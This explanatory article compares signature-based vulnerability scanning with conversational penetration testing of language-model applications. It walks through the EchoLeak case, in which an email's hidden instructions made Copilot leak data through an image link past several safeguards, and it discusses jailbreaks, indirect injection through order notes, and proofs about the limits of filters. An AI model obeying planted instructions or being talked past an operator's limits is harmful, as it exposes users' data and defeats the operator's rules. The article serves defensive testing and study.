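# Vulnerability Scanning and Conversational Penetration Testing of Language-Model Systems

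## What are vulnerability scanning and penetration testing, and what does a language model change?

Vulnerability scanning and penetration testing are two ways of looking for security weaknesses in a computer system. A conventional vulnerability scanner is a program that checks machines, software and web applications against a catalogue of known faults. In a penetration test, testers attack the system with the owner's permission to see how far they can get. Both practices developed around networks and servers. Many organisations' products now include language models, which are programs that take in text and produce more text. Anyone who can type can try to get such a model to do something its owner has forbidden. A conversational penetration test is an authorised attempt to do this, through dialogue or through text that the model reads.

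Suppose an online shop runs a web server, a database of orders and an assistant that relies on a language model. Customers write to the assistant, which looks up their orders. It is allowed to refund up to 50 dollars on its own but must pass larger refunds to a member of staff. The shop can lose money if an intruder gets into the server through a software fault, or if a customer talks the assistant into a refund the shop never meant to give.

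### Vulnerabilities, catalogues and signatures

The usual reference for the older kind of testing is Special Publication 800-115 of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American standards body. *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), as the publication is titled, defines a vulnerability as a weakness in an information system, or in the procedures and controls around it, that a threat could exploit or trigger. This definition is broad enough to cover both an outdated web server and an assistant that gives money to anyone who asks in the right way.

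Scanners work with something much narrower, known faults in particular products, which are listed in a public register called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). Each CVE entry has an identification number, a description and at least one public reference. CVE-2014-0160, better known as Heartbleed, is the entry for a fault in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, that let strangers read parts of a server's memory. The fault affected versions 1.0.1 to 1.0.1f, and version 1.0.1g fixed it.

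A signature is a stored pattern that a scanner uses to recognise a specific fault. It can be a version number in the affected range or the characteristic reply that a faulty server gives to a particular request.

A scanner that relies on signatures can report a fault that isn't there, which is called a false positive. Debian, a Linux distribution, repaired Heartbleed in its own package but kept the version number 1.0.1e, so a scanner that checked only the version number would have flagged a repaired server. A scanner can also miss a real fault, which is called a false negative. Heartbleed was in OpenSSL for about two years before anyone published it, and during that time no scanner had a signature for it.

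### The steps of a conventional scan

The scanner first finds the machines, or hosts, by sending small packets to a range of network addresses and noting which ones answer. This active probing can miss hosts that are switched off or behind a firewall. Scarfone and colleagues also describe a passive method, in which a program only listens to existing traffic. Listening takes longer and misses hosts that send no traffic.

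Next the scanner works out what each host is running. Programs accept connections on numbered ports, and the number is a clue to the program. Port 80, for example, usually means a web server. The scanner can also open a connection and read the banner, a line of text in which many programs give their name and version. Neither clue is certain. A host with ports 135, 139 and 445 open is probably a Windows machine, but it may be a Unix machine running Samba, a file-sharing program that uses the same ports. An administrator can also change a banner to hide which program is running.

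The scanner then checks this inventory against the catalogue. According to *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023), scanning usually requires a database of software versions and the vulnerabilities that affect each one, so it often concentrates on faults that have a CVE number. Some checks go beyond looking up a version. The scanner sends the host a request that would expose the fault and compares the response with the one in the signature.

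The last step is the report. *VPID* (2026), a design for a system that ranks vulnerabilities, takes its data from the open-source scanner OpenVAS. An OpenVAS report lists the affected hosts and ports, along with each vulnerability's identifier, severity score, technical description and recommended remedy. The score generally follows the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. CVSS has a base group of metrics for the fault itself, a temporal group for what changes over time and an environmental group for the place where the software runs. Because the score measures technical severity, *VPID* uses it as one of several inputs when estimating risk. Severity can differ from actual risk. In an example from Scarfone and colleagues, a scanner may rate a file server as a moderate risk because it sends passwords unencrypted, but if the server is open to the public and uses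 no passwords, the actual risk may be considerably lower.

Organisations repeat the whole procedure regularly. *Vulnerability scanning tools and services*, guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), says such tools can search regularly for new hosts and rescan to confirm whether a repair has worked. One strength of the method is that a known fault has a definite remedy, and a second scan can check within minutes or hours whether the remedy worked.

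### Scans with and without login credentials

A network scanner without a login has to infer most of its inventory from the outside. With a login, it can read the machine's own records of software and settings. Scarfone and colleagues distinguish network scans without credentials, network scans with administrator-level credentials, and local scans, which run from a scanner installed on the host. Local scans give more detail and also find faults that only someone already on the machine could exploit. A scan from inside the firewall usually uncovers more than one from the internet, but Scarfone and colleagues recommend doing both.

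Collecting the extra detail creates a security risk. *Better Internal Vulnerability Scanning With Authentication* notes that most tools request root or administrator credentials. An account with full rights on every machine is a valuable target for attackers. The paper recommends creating an account used only for scanning and giving it narrower rights where the tool allows.

### How accurate scanners are on their own ground

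*A quantitative evaluation of vulnerability scanning* (Holm, Sommestad and colleagues, 2011) compares seven of the most popular scanners. Security researchers and professionals set up a network of 28 hosts with various operating systems, services and vulnerabilities. Holm and colleagues then counted each scanner's false positives and false negatives, using data from scans with and without credentials. Scans with credentials were usable, but automated scanning could not accurately identify all the vulnerabilities in the network. It was more accurate on Windows hosts than on Linux hosts. Debian's practice of patching packages without changing the main version number may explain part of this difference, but is unlikely to explain all of it. Holm and colleagues recommend using scanners if credentials are available, but say that satisfactory accuracy also requires manual effort.

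Newer measurements have not overturned the result, although the scanners of 2011 are long out of date. *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (2020) tested the scanners that online merchants use to certify that they handle card payments safely. Of 29 faults that a scanner could detect from outside, the best product found 21. Another found 17 and required the merchant to repair only 10 of those before it would certify the site. Scans on that second scanner's infrastructure involved 147,038 requests and took more than three hours. Although much of the traffic tested for well-known kinds of fault, the scanners still missed faults of those kinds, such as SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into a web form.

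*A Performance Assessment of Free-to-Use Vulnerability Scanners* compared OpenVAS, Nessus, Nexpose and Tsunami, the last of which Google had released as open source in June 2020. For the accuracy test the authors used two virtual machines with deliberately old software, one running Windows and the other Linux, and they checked the most severe reported faults by hand. They measured accuracy as

true positives ÷ (true positives + false positives + false negatives).

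The best result was 50 per cent, for OpenVAS on the Windows machine. If anything, that figure overstates the tools' performance, because the list of real faults came from the scanners' own combined reports, so a fault that all of them missed was not counted. The share of reported faults that were real varied just as widely. It was 100 per cent for OpenVAS on the Linux machine and 50 per cent for Nexpose on both machines. Tsunami finished fastest and used the fewest resources because it had very few detection plug-ins, which also meant that it found almost nothing.

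A student thesis, *Evaluation of two vulnerability scanners accuracy and consistency in a cyber range*, compared OpenVAS and Nexpose reports with the software and vulnerabilities actually present on virtual computers. Neither scanner was both accurate and consistent from one scan to the next.

The most recent work concerns containers, which are packages of software that carry their own libraries. *Vexed by VEX tools* (2025) ran seven scanners on the same set of container images and found a general similarity of 0 per cent across all seven. The main cause was that databases map and name vulnerabilities differently. Counting only faults with a CVE number should have removed the naming problem, but similarity between tools rose only moderately, and the best pair reached 76 per cent. *Vulnerabilities, Secrets and Misconfiguration in the Highest-Exposure Docker Hub Images* (2026) repeated the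 comparison on a far larger scale with three scanners. Of 80.7 million distinct findings, 66.8 per cent came from only one scanner and 2.7 per cent from all three.

These last two studies measure whether scanners agree, not whether they are accurate. A finding that only one scanner reports may be a fault the others missed or a false alarm. Still, two tools that contradict each other about the same software cannot both be right, and a clean report from one of them is weak evidence that the software has no vulnerabilities. The practical advice has barely changed since 2008, when Scarfone and colleagues described using several scanners as common practice. *Vexed by VEX tools* recommends combining scanners whose results overlap little.

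One major advantage of conventional scanners is that when their results differ, an administrator can log in, check the installed version and its patches, and determine whether the fault is present.

### Penetration testing

Scarfone and colleagues describe penetration testing as mimicking real attacks to find ways around a system's security features. They class scanning as a technique for identifying and analysing targets, and penetration testing as a technique for validating vulnerabilities. A penetration tester confirms a fault by exploiting it, whereas a scanner checks only whether one may exist. Radack's *Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, NIST's summary of their publication, divides the techniques in the same way.

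The guide splits a penetration test into four phases: planning, discovery, attack and reporting. In planning, the testers and the owner agree on rules and goals, and management gives its approval. In discovery, the testers collect information and look for likely faults, often with a scanner, so a scan is commonly part of a penetration test. In the attack phase, they try to exploit the faults they have found, moving on to another if one attack fails. A successful exploit may reveal a part of the network they could not see before, in which case they return to discovery to examine it and then attack again. Reporting runs alongside the other three phases.

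This loop lets penetration testers find things that a scanner cannot. Scanners are good at finding what the guide calls surface vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses that exist in isolation. Suppose the shop's website has a public page with its staff's email addresses, and a login form that allows unlimited password guesses. A scanner may give each a low rating, but an attacker could get in by guessing passwords for the listed addresses. The guide warns that such low ratings can leave an assessor "falsely confident", and that scanners cannot detect vulnerabilities that appear only through "potentially unending combinations of attack patterns".

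Penetration tests are also expensive because they take skilled labour, and they can damage a live system. Scarfone and colleagues say one test a year may be enough, with regular scans in between. They recommend combining techniques because no single one gives a complete picture.

Programs can do both scanning and penetration testing, so the difference between the two is not whether a program or a person does the work. Metasploit, a penetration-testing tool mentioned in the 2023 analysis of undiscovered vulnerabilities, functions as a scanner with exploit modules attached, so the same program finds a fault and exploits it.

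The 2008 guide covers attacks by conversation separately, under the name social engineering, which it defines as attempts to trick someone into revealing information such as a password. Its example is a tester who telephones a help desk, poses as a user and asks for a password reset. The target of such a test was always a member of staff, since a convincing story had no effect on whether software granted a request.

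### What a language-model application consists of

The shop's assistant does take requests in conversation, and to see why that matters one needs to know its parts.

The model at the centre of the system takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The application samples one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete. Because of this sampling, the same message can get different replies. An assistant that refuses a request once may grant it the next time, even though the software has not changed.

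The application assembles the text that the model receives. This text starts with the system prompt, in which the operator (here the shop) instructs the model to discuss only orders, refund no more than 50 dollars per order, and pass larger claims to staff. The model does not retain earlier turns, so the application sends the conversation history each time. The application may also add retrieved documents, such as the returns policy or the record of an order, including any note the customer typed at checkout.

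Tools let the model act. The model writes a request in a fixed format, and ordinary code carries it out. The shop's assistant has separate tools for looking up orders, paying refunds and opening cases for the staff. Many applications also have filters, separate programs that check text going into or out of the model. The shop's filter stops any reply that contains a card number.

The system prompt, the customer's messages and the retrieved documents all reach the model as one sequence of text. Developers mark where each part begins and train models to give the operator's instructions precedence, but this precedence is a learned tendency. The model's response depends on the whole text, including the shop's rule and any reasons the customer gives for not applying it today. By contrast, a login page compares a password with a stored value in code, so a visitor's arguments don't affect the result.

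Whether a user can get around a rule depends largely on where the operator puts it. The shop's developers wrote the 50-dollar limit only into the system prompt, and the refund tool pays any amount up to the price of the order. If they had also put the limit into the tool's code, a user could not get more than 50 dollars for a single order by arguing with the assistant.

A conventional scan of this shop is still worthwhile because it may find an outdated OpenSSL on the web server or a default password on the database. But it can't detect the assistant's readiness to pay, because no version number or fixed reply marks that weakness.

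### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

NIST's guide describes testing as comparing actual with expected behaviour. For a web server, the expected behaviour is mostly common knowledge; for example, it should not expose its memory to outsiders. For a language-model system, the expected behaviour is what the operator, here the shop, has specified that it may and may not say or do, so a test cannot check what the specification leaves out. If the shop had written "50 dollars" without "per order", nobody could say whether four refunds of 45 dollars on the same order broke the rule.

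A jailbreak is user input that gets a model to do something its developer or operator forbade. For example, a customer might persuade a shop's assistant to refund the full 180 dollars they paid for a coffee machine, against the operator's rules. A customer might also get the model to write something its developer trained it to refuse everywhere.

Prompt injection means placing instructions in a model's input that override those of its operator or user. It is indirect when the instructions arrive in a document, an email or a web page. In the shop, someone might put an instruction in the note field of an order, and the assistant would read it when it looked up the order. The person using the assistant may be an honest member of staff who doesn't know about the note. The name recalls SQL injection, in which a database runs a visitor's text as a command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection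 by passing the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, but language models have no equally reliable way to separate instructions from other text.

The terms "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" overlap. A customer who types a message that overrides the shop's instructions has done both, and writers differ on which term they prefer. The distinction is most useful for working out who the attacker might be. A jailbreak comes from the user, while an indirect injection can come from anyone whose text the system reads.

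A person or a program can carry out either kind of attack, and each can send a prewritten list of messages or adapt to the assistant's replies. A program can adapt by using a second language model to write each new message based on the last reply. An experiment that compares a skilled person with a fixed list of prompts therefore changes both whether the tester is human and whether the tester adapts.

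## What can a signature-based scanner establish about a language-model system, and what can it not?

The shop's assistant runs on an ordinary computer with ordinary software, and its replies go into web pages and databases. All of these can have catalogued faults, which an intruder can exploit without persuading the assistant to do anything. A conventional scan therefore covers a large part of the system. It does not cover how the assistant responds to a persuasive customer, and some popular explanations for this limit are wrong.

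### Faults around the model

If the shop runs its own copy of a language model, it needs serving software to load the model and answer requests from the shop's website. A scanner can look up the versions of this software and the libraries it uses in its catalogue, as it does for a web server. A port scan may also find an exposed endpoint, an address where the serving software takes requests from anyone on the internet without a login. A stranger who found it could use the model at the shop's expense, without the shop's instructions or filters.

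The model itself comes as a file, which can be risky to open because some formats can hold program code alongside the weights, the numbers that determine the model's output. PyTorch, a library that many developers use to load and run models, has a setting that is supposed to load only the weights. In versions up to 2.5.1, a fault listed as CVE-2025-32434 let a malicious file run commands even with this setting on. Version 2.6.0 fixed it. A scanner that can log in to the shop's machine can read the PyTorch version, report the fault and later confirm the update.

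Other faults arise where the model's output enters another program. *3 Vulnerabilities in Generative AI Systems and How Penetration Testing Can Help* (Rey, 2025) describes two. The first is cross-site scripting, which web testers looked for long before language models existed. If a web page displays the model's reply without checking it, the reply can contain a script that runs in the reader's browser. The second fault is giving the model more access than its job requires. In Rey's demonstration, a model meant to help users query particular datasets had broad access to the database, and suitable prompts got it to return other customers' financial transactions. Rey works for Schellman, which sells such tests, and his team configured the demonstration. It shows that the fault is possible, but not how common it is.

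A conventional scanner can find part of each fault. With a login, it can list the tables that the assistant's database account may read. If the account can read every customer's payments, the permission is too broad, whatever the model does with it. The scanner can also check whether the shop's web page has a content security policy, a list of the sites from which the browser may load images and scripts. The fixes for these faults work however a customer words a request. Once the shop removes the account's access to the payments table, the assistant cannot read the table through that account, even if a customer persuades it to try.

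The trade publication SC Media makes the common claim that standard penetration tests of AI applications cover interfaces, authentication and data handling but miss attacks on the model's behaviour. In practice, an attacker can combine attacks on the model's behaviour with attacks on these other areas, as a well-documented case from 2025 shows.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions using their emails and files. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security found that they could make it leak internal data by sending an employee a single email, without the employee clicking on anything. Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct the attack in *EchoLeak*, using the name the researchers gave it. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, it retrieved the email along with other material. Instructions in the email led the model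 to put confidential details into the web address of an image in its reply. The employee's program automatically requested the image, sending the details to the attacker's server.

Microsoft had safeguards along this route. A classifier, a program trained to sort text into categories, checked incoming text for prompt injection, but the email read like ordinary business correspondence. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's replies but missed one way of writing them. A content security policy blocked images from unknown sites but allowed a Microsoft service that would fetch an outside address on request.

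Reddy and Gujral match each step to the standard lists of weaknesses that testers use. The email is a prompt injection, the link in the reply is insecure output handling, and the use of Microsoft's own service is server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a trusted server to send a request for them. Web testers already knew how to look for request forgery. But the weaknesses in the web software exposed confidential data only because the model had followed instructions in an email from a stranger.

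EchoLeak has been described as the first known case in which prompt injection extracted data from an AI system in regular use. Researchers demonstrated the attack, and Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had used it maliciously. The company fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before the public announcement on 11 June, and told Fortune (2025) that customers did not need to do anything.

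EchoLeak has a catalogue entry, CVE-2025-32711. The copy in the vulnerability database GCVE (2025) names the product, describes the fault in one sentence and gives severity scores of 9.3 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. It has only a hyphen where the Heartbleed entry has a range of versions, and it is tagged "exclusively-hosted-service". Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, so a customer's network contains no copy of the faulty part for a scanner to inspect. The scanner could match the product name alone, but it would then flag every company that uses Copilot, both before and after the repair.

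Microsoft Security Response Center's *Toward greater transparency* (2024) explains why such entries exist. Cloud providers used to disclose faults in their services only when customers had to act. Microsoft decided to issue CVE numbers for all critical cloud faults, and uses the "exclusively hosted" tag to mark those that require no customer action. GCVE lists two later Copilot faults with this tag. CVE-2025-53787 is an information leak from August 2025, and CVE-2025-59252 was added in October.

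EchoLeak shows that a CVE number doesn't guarantee a usable signature. The reason could be prompt injection, but it could also be cloud hosting, because Microsoft's policy applies to critical faults of any kind in its cloud services. Telling the two apart requires asking what a scanner could do if the shop ran the model on its own machine.

### Why a model's version does not mark its fault

On the shop's machine, a scanner can read the model's name and version and confirm that the file is a particular release. A signature works if the systems that match its pattern are the ones that have the fault. For example, all the OpenSSL versions with Heartbleed contained the same few lines of code, which failed to check a length, and correcting those lines removed the fault.

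No particular lines of code make the assistant willing to pay a 180-dollar refund. Its replies come from billions of weights, and nobody can tell by inspecting them which messages will succeed. With the same weights, the assistant can refuse a refund request and then grant it when it is worded differently. The fault therefore lies in the combination of model and text, and the scanner can identify only the model.

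A signature for the model does not cover what the operator adds. It would give the same result for a shop that sets a 50-dollar refund limit only in the system prompt and for one that sets it in the refund tool's code, although only the first limit can be bypassed by persuasion. The first shop can also rewrite its system prompt in a minute, which may make the assistant easier or harder to persuade without changing any version number. A catalogue could in principle list the whole configuration, including the prompt and the tools, but someone would first have to test that configuration through dialogue, and the entry would be of little use to a shop with a different one.

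Randomness in a model's replies makes a fault more laborious to measure, but it doesn't make the fault impossible to reproduce. SC Media overstates the problem when it argues that standard methods can't produce reproducible exploits because replies vary even when the input stays the same. A single attempt proves little, but a tester can send the same text many times and report how often it works. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the part of NIST that evaluates AI systems, tried each of five attacks 25 times in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. Whoever runs a model can also turn off random sampling, so that the application always picks the most probable token. The assistant would still refuse some wordings and accept others, so randomness isn't what prevents the fault from having a signature.

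### The comparison with SQL injection

Scanners and programmers have learned to handle SQL injection fairly well. Suppose the shop's order page builds a database command by pasting the order number a visitor types between two quotation marks. A visitor who types a quotation mark can end the order number early, and the database then treats the rest of the input as part of the command. The remedy is a parameterised query, which sends the command and the visitor's text separately. The command's structure is already settled when the text arrives, so the text cannot change it.

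In December 2025, the NCSC warned against carrying this remedy over to language models. The usual countermeasures are training the model to prioritise instructions, marking other text as data and detecting hostile input. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, describes them as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not have one. These countermeasures can make an attack less likely to succeed, but they do not provide the guarantee that a parameterised query does.

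The lack of a guarantee affects testing as well as repair. If a program's source code shows that every database command has a fixed structure and uses parameters for visitors' text, a reviewer can rule out SQL injection through those commands without sending any hostile input. No known feature of a system prompt or a model file would let a reviewer rule out prompt injection in the same way.

David C writes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is. He bases this on how current models work, not on a proof about every possible design. NIST gives the same diagnosis of current systems. David C advises designers to use ordinary code to limit what the system can do. He recommends a rule, taken from an online discussion, that when a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. In the shop, an assistant reading a customer's note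 could then do only what the customer is allowed to do. A reviewer can check this kind of restriction in the code.

### Are there simply too many possible inputs?

Another popular explanation is that nobody can test a language model properly because people can type an unlimited number of things. David C uses a version of it when he warns against lists of known bad phrases because there are "infinite ways to rephrase an attack".

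*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) proves that there are infinitely many adversarial prompts, which are prompts that produce behaviour the system is supposed to prevent. If there were finitely many, one would be the longest. But an attacker could add a harmless request before it and tell the system to ignore that request, which would make a longer prompt that still worked. The proof requires that prompts can be of any length and that the added text does not stop the attack from working.

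This argument also applies to SQL injection, yet testers can say a good deal about SQL injection without trying every possible string. Someone with a working injection string can usually pad it with spaces, so the number of such strings is unlimited too. Setting a maximum length does not distinguish the two cases, because both sets are still too large to try one by one. There are more than 10^197 ways to fill 100 characters with letters, digits and punctuation, and a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can receive 10^500 different messages of 100 tokens.

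They can do so because SQL has a grammar. A visitor's text goes into a known place in the command, such as between quotation marks or where a number belongs, and the grammar determines what text can break out of that place. If the text goes between quotation marks, for instance, a tester can check whether the program neutralises a quotation mark within it. If the program treats all text in that field alike, the result also holds for countless other inputs that differ only in the surrounding words. The tester can therefore sort an unlimited number of strings into a manageable number of classes and try examples from each. Developers can use the grammar to work out which cases a scanner should cover, although scanners still miss SQL injection faults, as the payment-card tests of 2020 showed.

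Persuasive messages have no comparable grammar. Testers group them by method, such as false claims of authority, role-play and appeals to sympathy. These groups help testers decide what to try, but a result for one message does not carry over to the rest of its group. If the shop's assistant rejects one customer's claim to be the manager, it may still accept the claim from another customer who gives different details or makes it later in the conversation. No known rule predicts which differences between two messages will change the reply.

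A single pattern can match infinitely many strings, so an infinite number of strings does not by itself defeat pattern matching. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) point out in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that a program can exactly enforce a ban on phrasings that fit a regular pattern. But such a ban also catches harmless messages that quote a banned phrase, and misses attacks that avoid the banned phrasings.

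### Wolf and colleagues on eliciting unwanted behaviour

Two mathematical results from 2023 seem to go further and show that a complete defence is impossible. They concern models and filters, but they are also relevant to catalogues, because an operator with a complete and accurate catalogue of successful attack texts could build a perfect filter by blocking exactly those texts.

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, study models that developers have trained to make unwanted behaviour less likely. They treat such a model as a mixture of two sources of text, one well-behaved and one ill-behaved:

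P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

P is the probability that the model gives to a piece of text. P₋ and P₊ are the probabilities from the ill-behaved and the well-behaved source, and α is the ill-behaved source's share before anyone has typed anything. Training can make α tiny, but the shares change with the text in front of the model:

odds of the ill-behaved source = α/(1 − α) × P₋(text)/P₊(text)

If the conversation so far is much more likely to come from the ill-behaved source, the model will continue it as that source would.

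The main assumption is that the two sources remain distinguishable however long the text is, meaning that each further sentence from the ill-behaved source raises the logarithm of the ratio P₋/P₊ by more than some fixed amount β on average. If α is about 15 in a billion and β is 5, each sentence multiplies the odds by roughly 150. The odds in favour of the ill-behaved source are then about 1 to 20 after three sentences and about 7 to 1 after four.

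To state the theorem, Wolf and colleagues give every sentence a score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). They assume that the ill-behaved source's expected score is never above some negative number γ, whatever the prompt. For any small margin ε, there is then a prompt that brings the whole model's expected score below γ + ε, and a sufficient length for it, in sentences, is

(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4) / β.

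α appears only inside a logarithm, so making the behaviour a thousand times rarer adds just 6.9/β sentences. Wolf and colleagues estimate log 1/α at 18 to 30 and β at 5 to 20 for models in Meta's LLaMA family. With ε at 0.1, the formula gives two to seven sentences.

The result also covers some common defences. If the operator puts a protective system prompt before the conversation, the attacker's text has to grow roughly in proportion to the prompt's length. If the application generates n replies and keeps the best-behaved one, the attacker needs only about (log n)/β more sentences. In a conversation, the model's own good replies become part of the text and counteract the attacker's messages, so the attacker needs more text in total than in a single message.

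Wolf and colleagues also tried the method on Llama 2 13B chat, a model from 2023. They could not extract an ill-behaved source from it, so they trained a second model to show an unwanted attitude and used that model's sentences as the prompt. The chat model's replies shifted towards the attitude after about three sentences, in line with the estimate, and a standard protective prompt delayed the shift by about one sentence. The behaviours they examined, disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, are attitudes expressed in text, which are quite different from issuing a refund that breaks a shop's rules.

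The theorem applies only to behaviour from a source that stays distinguishable and stays bad. People often leave out this key assumption and shorten the theorem to the claim that a suitable prompt can bring out any behaviour that has a probability above zero. Language models of the usual design give every possible token a probability above zero, so the short version would apply to anything anyone could write. Wolf and colleagues do not show that overpaying a customer meets the theorem's conditions, and their result covers only what the model writes, not what the refund tool will pay.

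Later theorems of this type depend on their assumptions just as much. *Mission Impossible* (2024) assumes that an attacker can find prompts that move the model's output some limited distance towards harmful replies, and from this derives a high probability of jailbreaking. Testing is needed to find out whether anyone can do this to the shop's assistant, and how far they can move its output.

### Glukhov and colleagues on filtering by meaning

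*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes syntactic filters from semantic ones. A syntactic filter looks for particular strings, such as words on a list. A semantic filter is supposed to block text because of what it means or does, for example because it is working malware. The paper gives two separate arguments against perfect semantic filters.

The first concerns text that describes a computer program. Rice's theorem applies to any property of what a program computes that some programs have and others lack. Whether a program has such a property is undecidable, which means that no algorithm can answer correctly for every program. A filter that has to block programs according to their behaviour therefore cannot get every case right. The theorem assumes machines with unlimited memory, and Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that it "does not technically apply"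 to real computers, whose memory is limited.

Their second argument does cover texts of limited length. It assumes that the model can apply any code the user describes to its output, and that the user can decode the result but the filter does not have the code. It also counts a coded version of a forbidden text as forbidden. Suppose a filter allows some replies and blocks others. For any allowed reply and any forbidden one, some code turns the forbidden reply into the allowed one. The filter cannot detect whether the user asked for that code, so it has to block the allowed reply too. The same applies to every other allowed reply, so the filter must either block everything or allow everything.

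The shop's filter for card numbers would fail if the model wrote the digits in a code made up of product names. The proof makes a strong assumption, though, that the model can carry out any code correctly. Glukhov and colleagues note that language models often make mistakes in arithmetic, but say that a model with a tool for running programs could meet the requirement. They also expect real attackers to use general methods such as encryption, because they won't know in advance which replies the filter allows. Encrypted text usually looks like gibberish, and a shop could block gibberish without losing much.

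Glukhov and colleagues also describe a problem that doesn't involve codes. A user can ask for several permitted pieces in separate conversations and combine them into something forbidden. A filter that judges each reply separately would miss this because each reply is permitted. Similarly, four $45 refunds on one order would get past a check on single payments.

A filter must be fast to be practical. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that some models cannot be protected by a filter that runs much faster than the model, assuming that secure time-lock puzzles exist. These puzzles are quick to make but take a long time to solve. An attacker hides a harmful request in one. The model takes the time to solve it, but the faster filter cannot distinguish the puzzle from a harmless prompt. The proof does not establish this for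 every model, and Ball and colleagues concede that the one they construct may behave in a contrived way.

### What the proofs leave open for a finite model

A real model has a finite vocabulary and a limited context window (the amount of text it can take in at once), so it can receive only finitely many inputs. In principle, someone could run the model on each input and record the results in a table, so undecidability does not rule out a complete catalogue. The table is impractical, however, because it would need 10^500 entries for messages of 100 tokens alone, and nobody knows a much shorter description that could replace it.

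Amer and colleagues state that if a model can produce every finite string, a program can block all forbidden outputs and allow all others exactly when the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can always tell whether an output breaks it. If the policy is undecidable, any filter that blocks everything forbidden also blocks infinitely many permitted outputs. They add that exact enforcement can be possible when outputs have a limited length. These results are compatible with Glukhov and colleagues' argument about codes because Amer and colleagues assume that the policy is a fixed set of strings, whereas in the argument about codes, whether a reply is forbidden depends on what the user can decode. A filter without that information cannot determine whether the reply is forbidden, however much computing power it has.

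The shop's refund rule is easy to enforce because the amount and the order number are plain data. The refund tool can add up what the shop has already refunded on an order and refuse any refund that would take the total above 50 dollars. Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor can exactly enforce a ban on a specified set of harmful actions if it observes every action and can stop each one in time. A rule that the assistant must never mislead a customer is much harder to enforce, because whether a reply misleads depends on what it means and what the customer already believes. The shop could avoid this problem by letting the assistant send only replies from a list that staff have approved, but Glukhov and colleagues note that this makes the model less useful.

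Amer and colleagues state that their theorem gives no lower limit on the average error rate. A filter can misclassify infinitely many strings that no customer will ever type. Similarly, a proof that a harmful prompt exists doesn't show how to find it or how often attackers will succeed. Fred Cohen proved a similar result in the 1980s, that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it is a virus, but people still use virus scanners and the scanners still catch viruses.

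The proofs therefore mean that nobody can promise perfect filtering in general, but they do not show how well a catalogue could work for the shop's assistant. The practical evidence is more relevant to that question, and so far nobody has found a pattern in a model file or a set of messages that reliably identifies which messages will succeed.

### Known attack texts as signatures

One could object that such patterns already exist, because people have collected many texts that have worked against language models. A scanner could send these texts to the assistant and record which ones succeed. If one gets the assistant to pay 180 dollars, the shop knows that its system is vulnerable to that text and can show the conversation to its developers.

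A list of failed attacks is much weaker evidence. OpenSSL 1.0.1g is safe from Heartbleed because it checks the length in every request, so an attacker gains nothing by writing the request differently. But the assistant's refusal of a known text shows only how it responded to that text on that occasion. NIST reports that in tests of a model from late 2024, the strongest known attack succeeded in 11 per cent of hijacking scenarios, while an attack that testers developed for that model succeeded in 81 per cent.

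Known attack texts are still useful for checking whether a repaired fault has returned. The shop can resend the same text after the repair, and again whenever it changes the model or the system prompt. It can also block exact copies of a text circulating online, which stops people who copy attacks without understanding them. Reddy and Gujral recommend keeping detectors for known injection patterns up to date as one of several layers of defence, even though the EchoLeak email got past Microsoft's detector.

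If the assistant refused all 500 texts on a list, the shop can report that result, and should include the date of the list and the number of times it tried each text. The shop cannot conclude that the assistant would refuse a customer who makes the same request in new words.

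## How is a conversational penetration test carried out?

A tester checking whether a customer can talk the shop's assistant into a 180-dollar refund has no catalogue to work through, but still works in phases. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026) lists eight, in order: planning, reconnaissance, attack surface mapping, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a nonprofit foundation that publishes security guidance. Red teaming means testing a system by acting as its attacker.

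The first four phases and the reporting phase follow the steps of a conventional penetration test fairly closely. Persistence is about whether an attack's effects outlast the conversation, and remediation covers the repair and what follows it. The manual is one organisation's procedure. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) points out that the field has not agreed on the scope, structure or assessment of such tests.

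### Permission, rules and the choice of attacker

The shop first gives written permission that names the systems the testers may attack, the test dates and a person to call if something goes wrong. If another company hosts the model or handles the payments, the testers also need to know what that company allows. A test on the live shop could pay out real money and expose real orders, so the shop sets up a copy with invented customers and a dummy payment account. OWASP's *AI security testing* says a test should use the same model version, prompts, tools and permissions as the live system. Testers should also send their attacks through the application, so that the attacks meet the same filters as a customer's messages.

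The shop and the testers then write down the intended behaviour precisely enough to test. Under their rules, the assistant may refund at most 50 dollars in total per order, may send refunds only to the original payment method and must pass larger claims to staff. The shop's system prompt doesn't mention promises, so the owner has to decide whether the assistant breaks a rule if it promises a refund of 180 dollars but pays nothing.

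In *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*, Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2025) count an attack as successful only if the system carries out a specific unauthorised action that serves the attacker. A failure in which the assistant gets confused and does nothing doesn't count, because the attacker gains nothing. To find the forbidden actions, they ran 50 airline customer-service tasks on an agent with no policy to follow. They compared its actions with the permitted ones, checked the differences by hand and found 20 tasks in which the customer's request would break the policy. The shop could list its own forbidden actions in the same way, by working out what the assistant would do if it granted every request.

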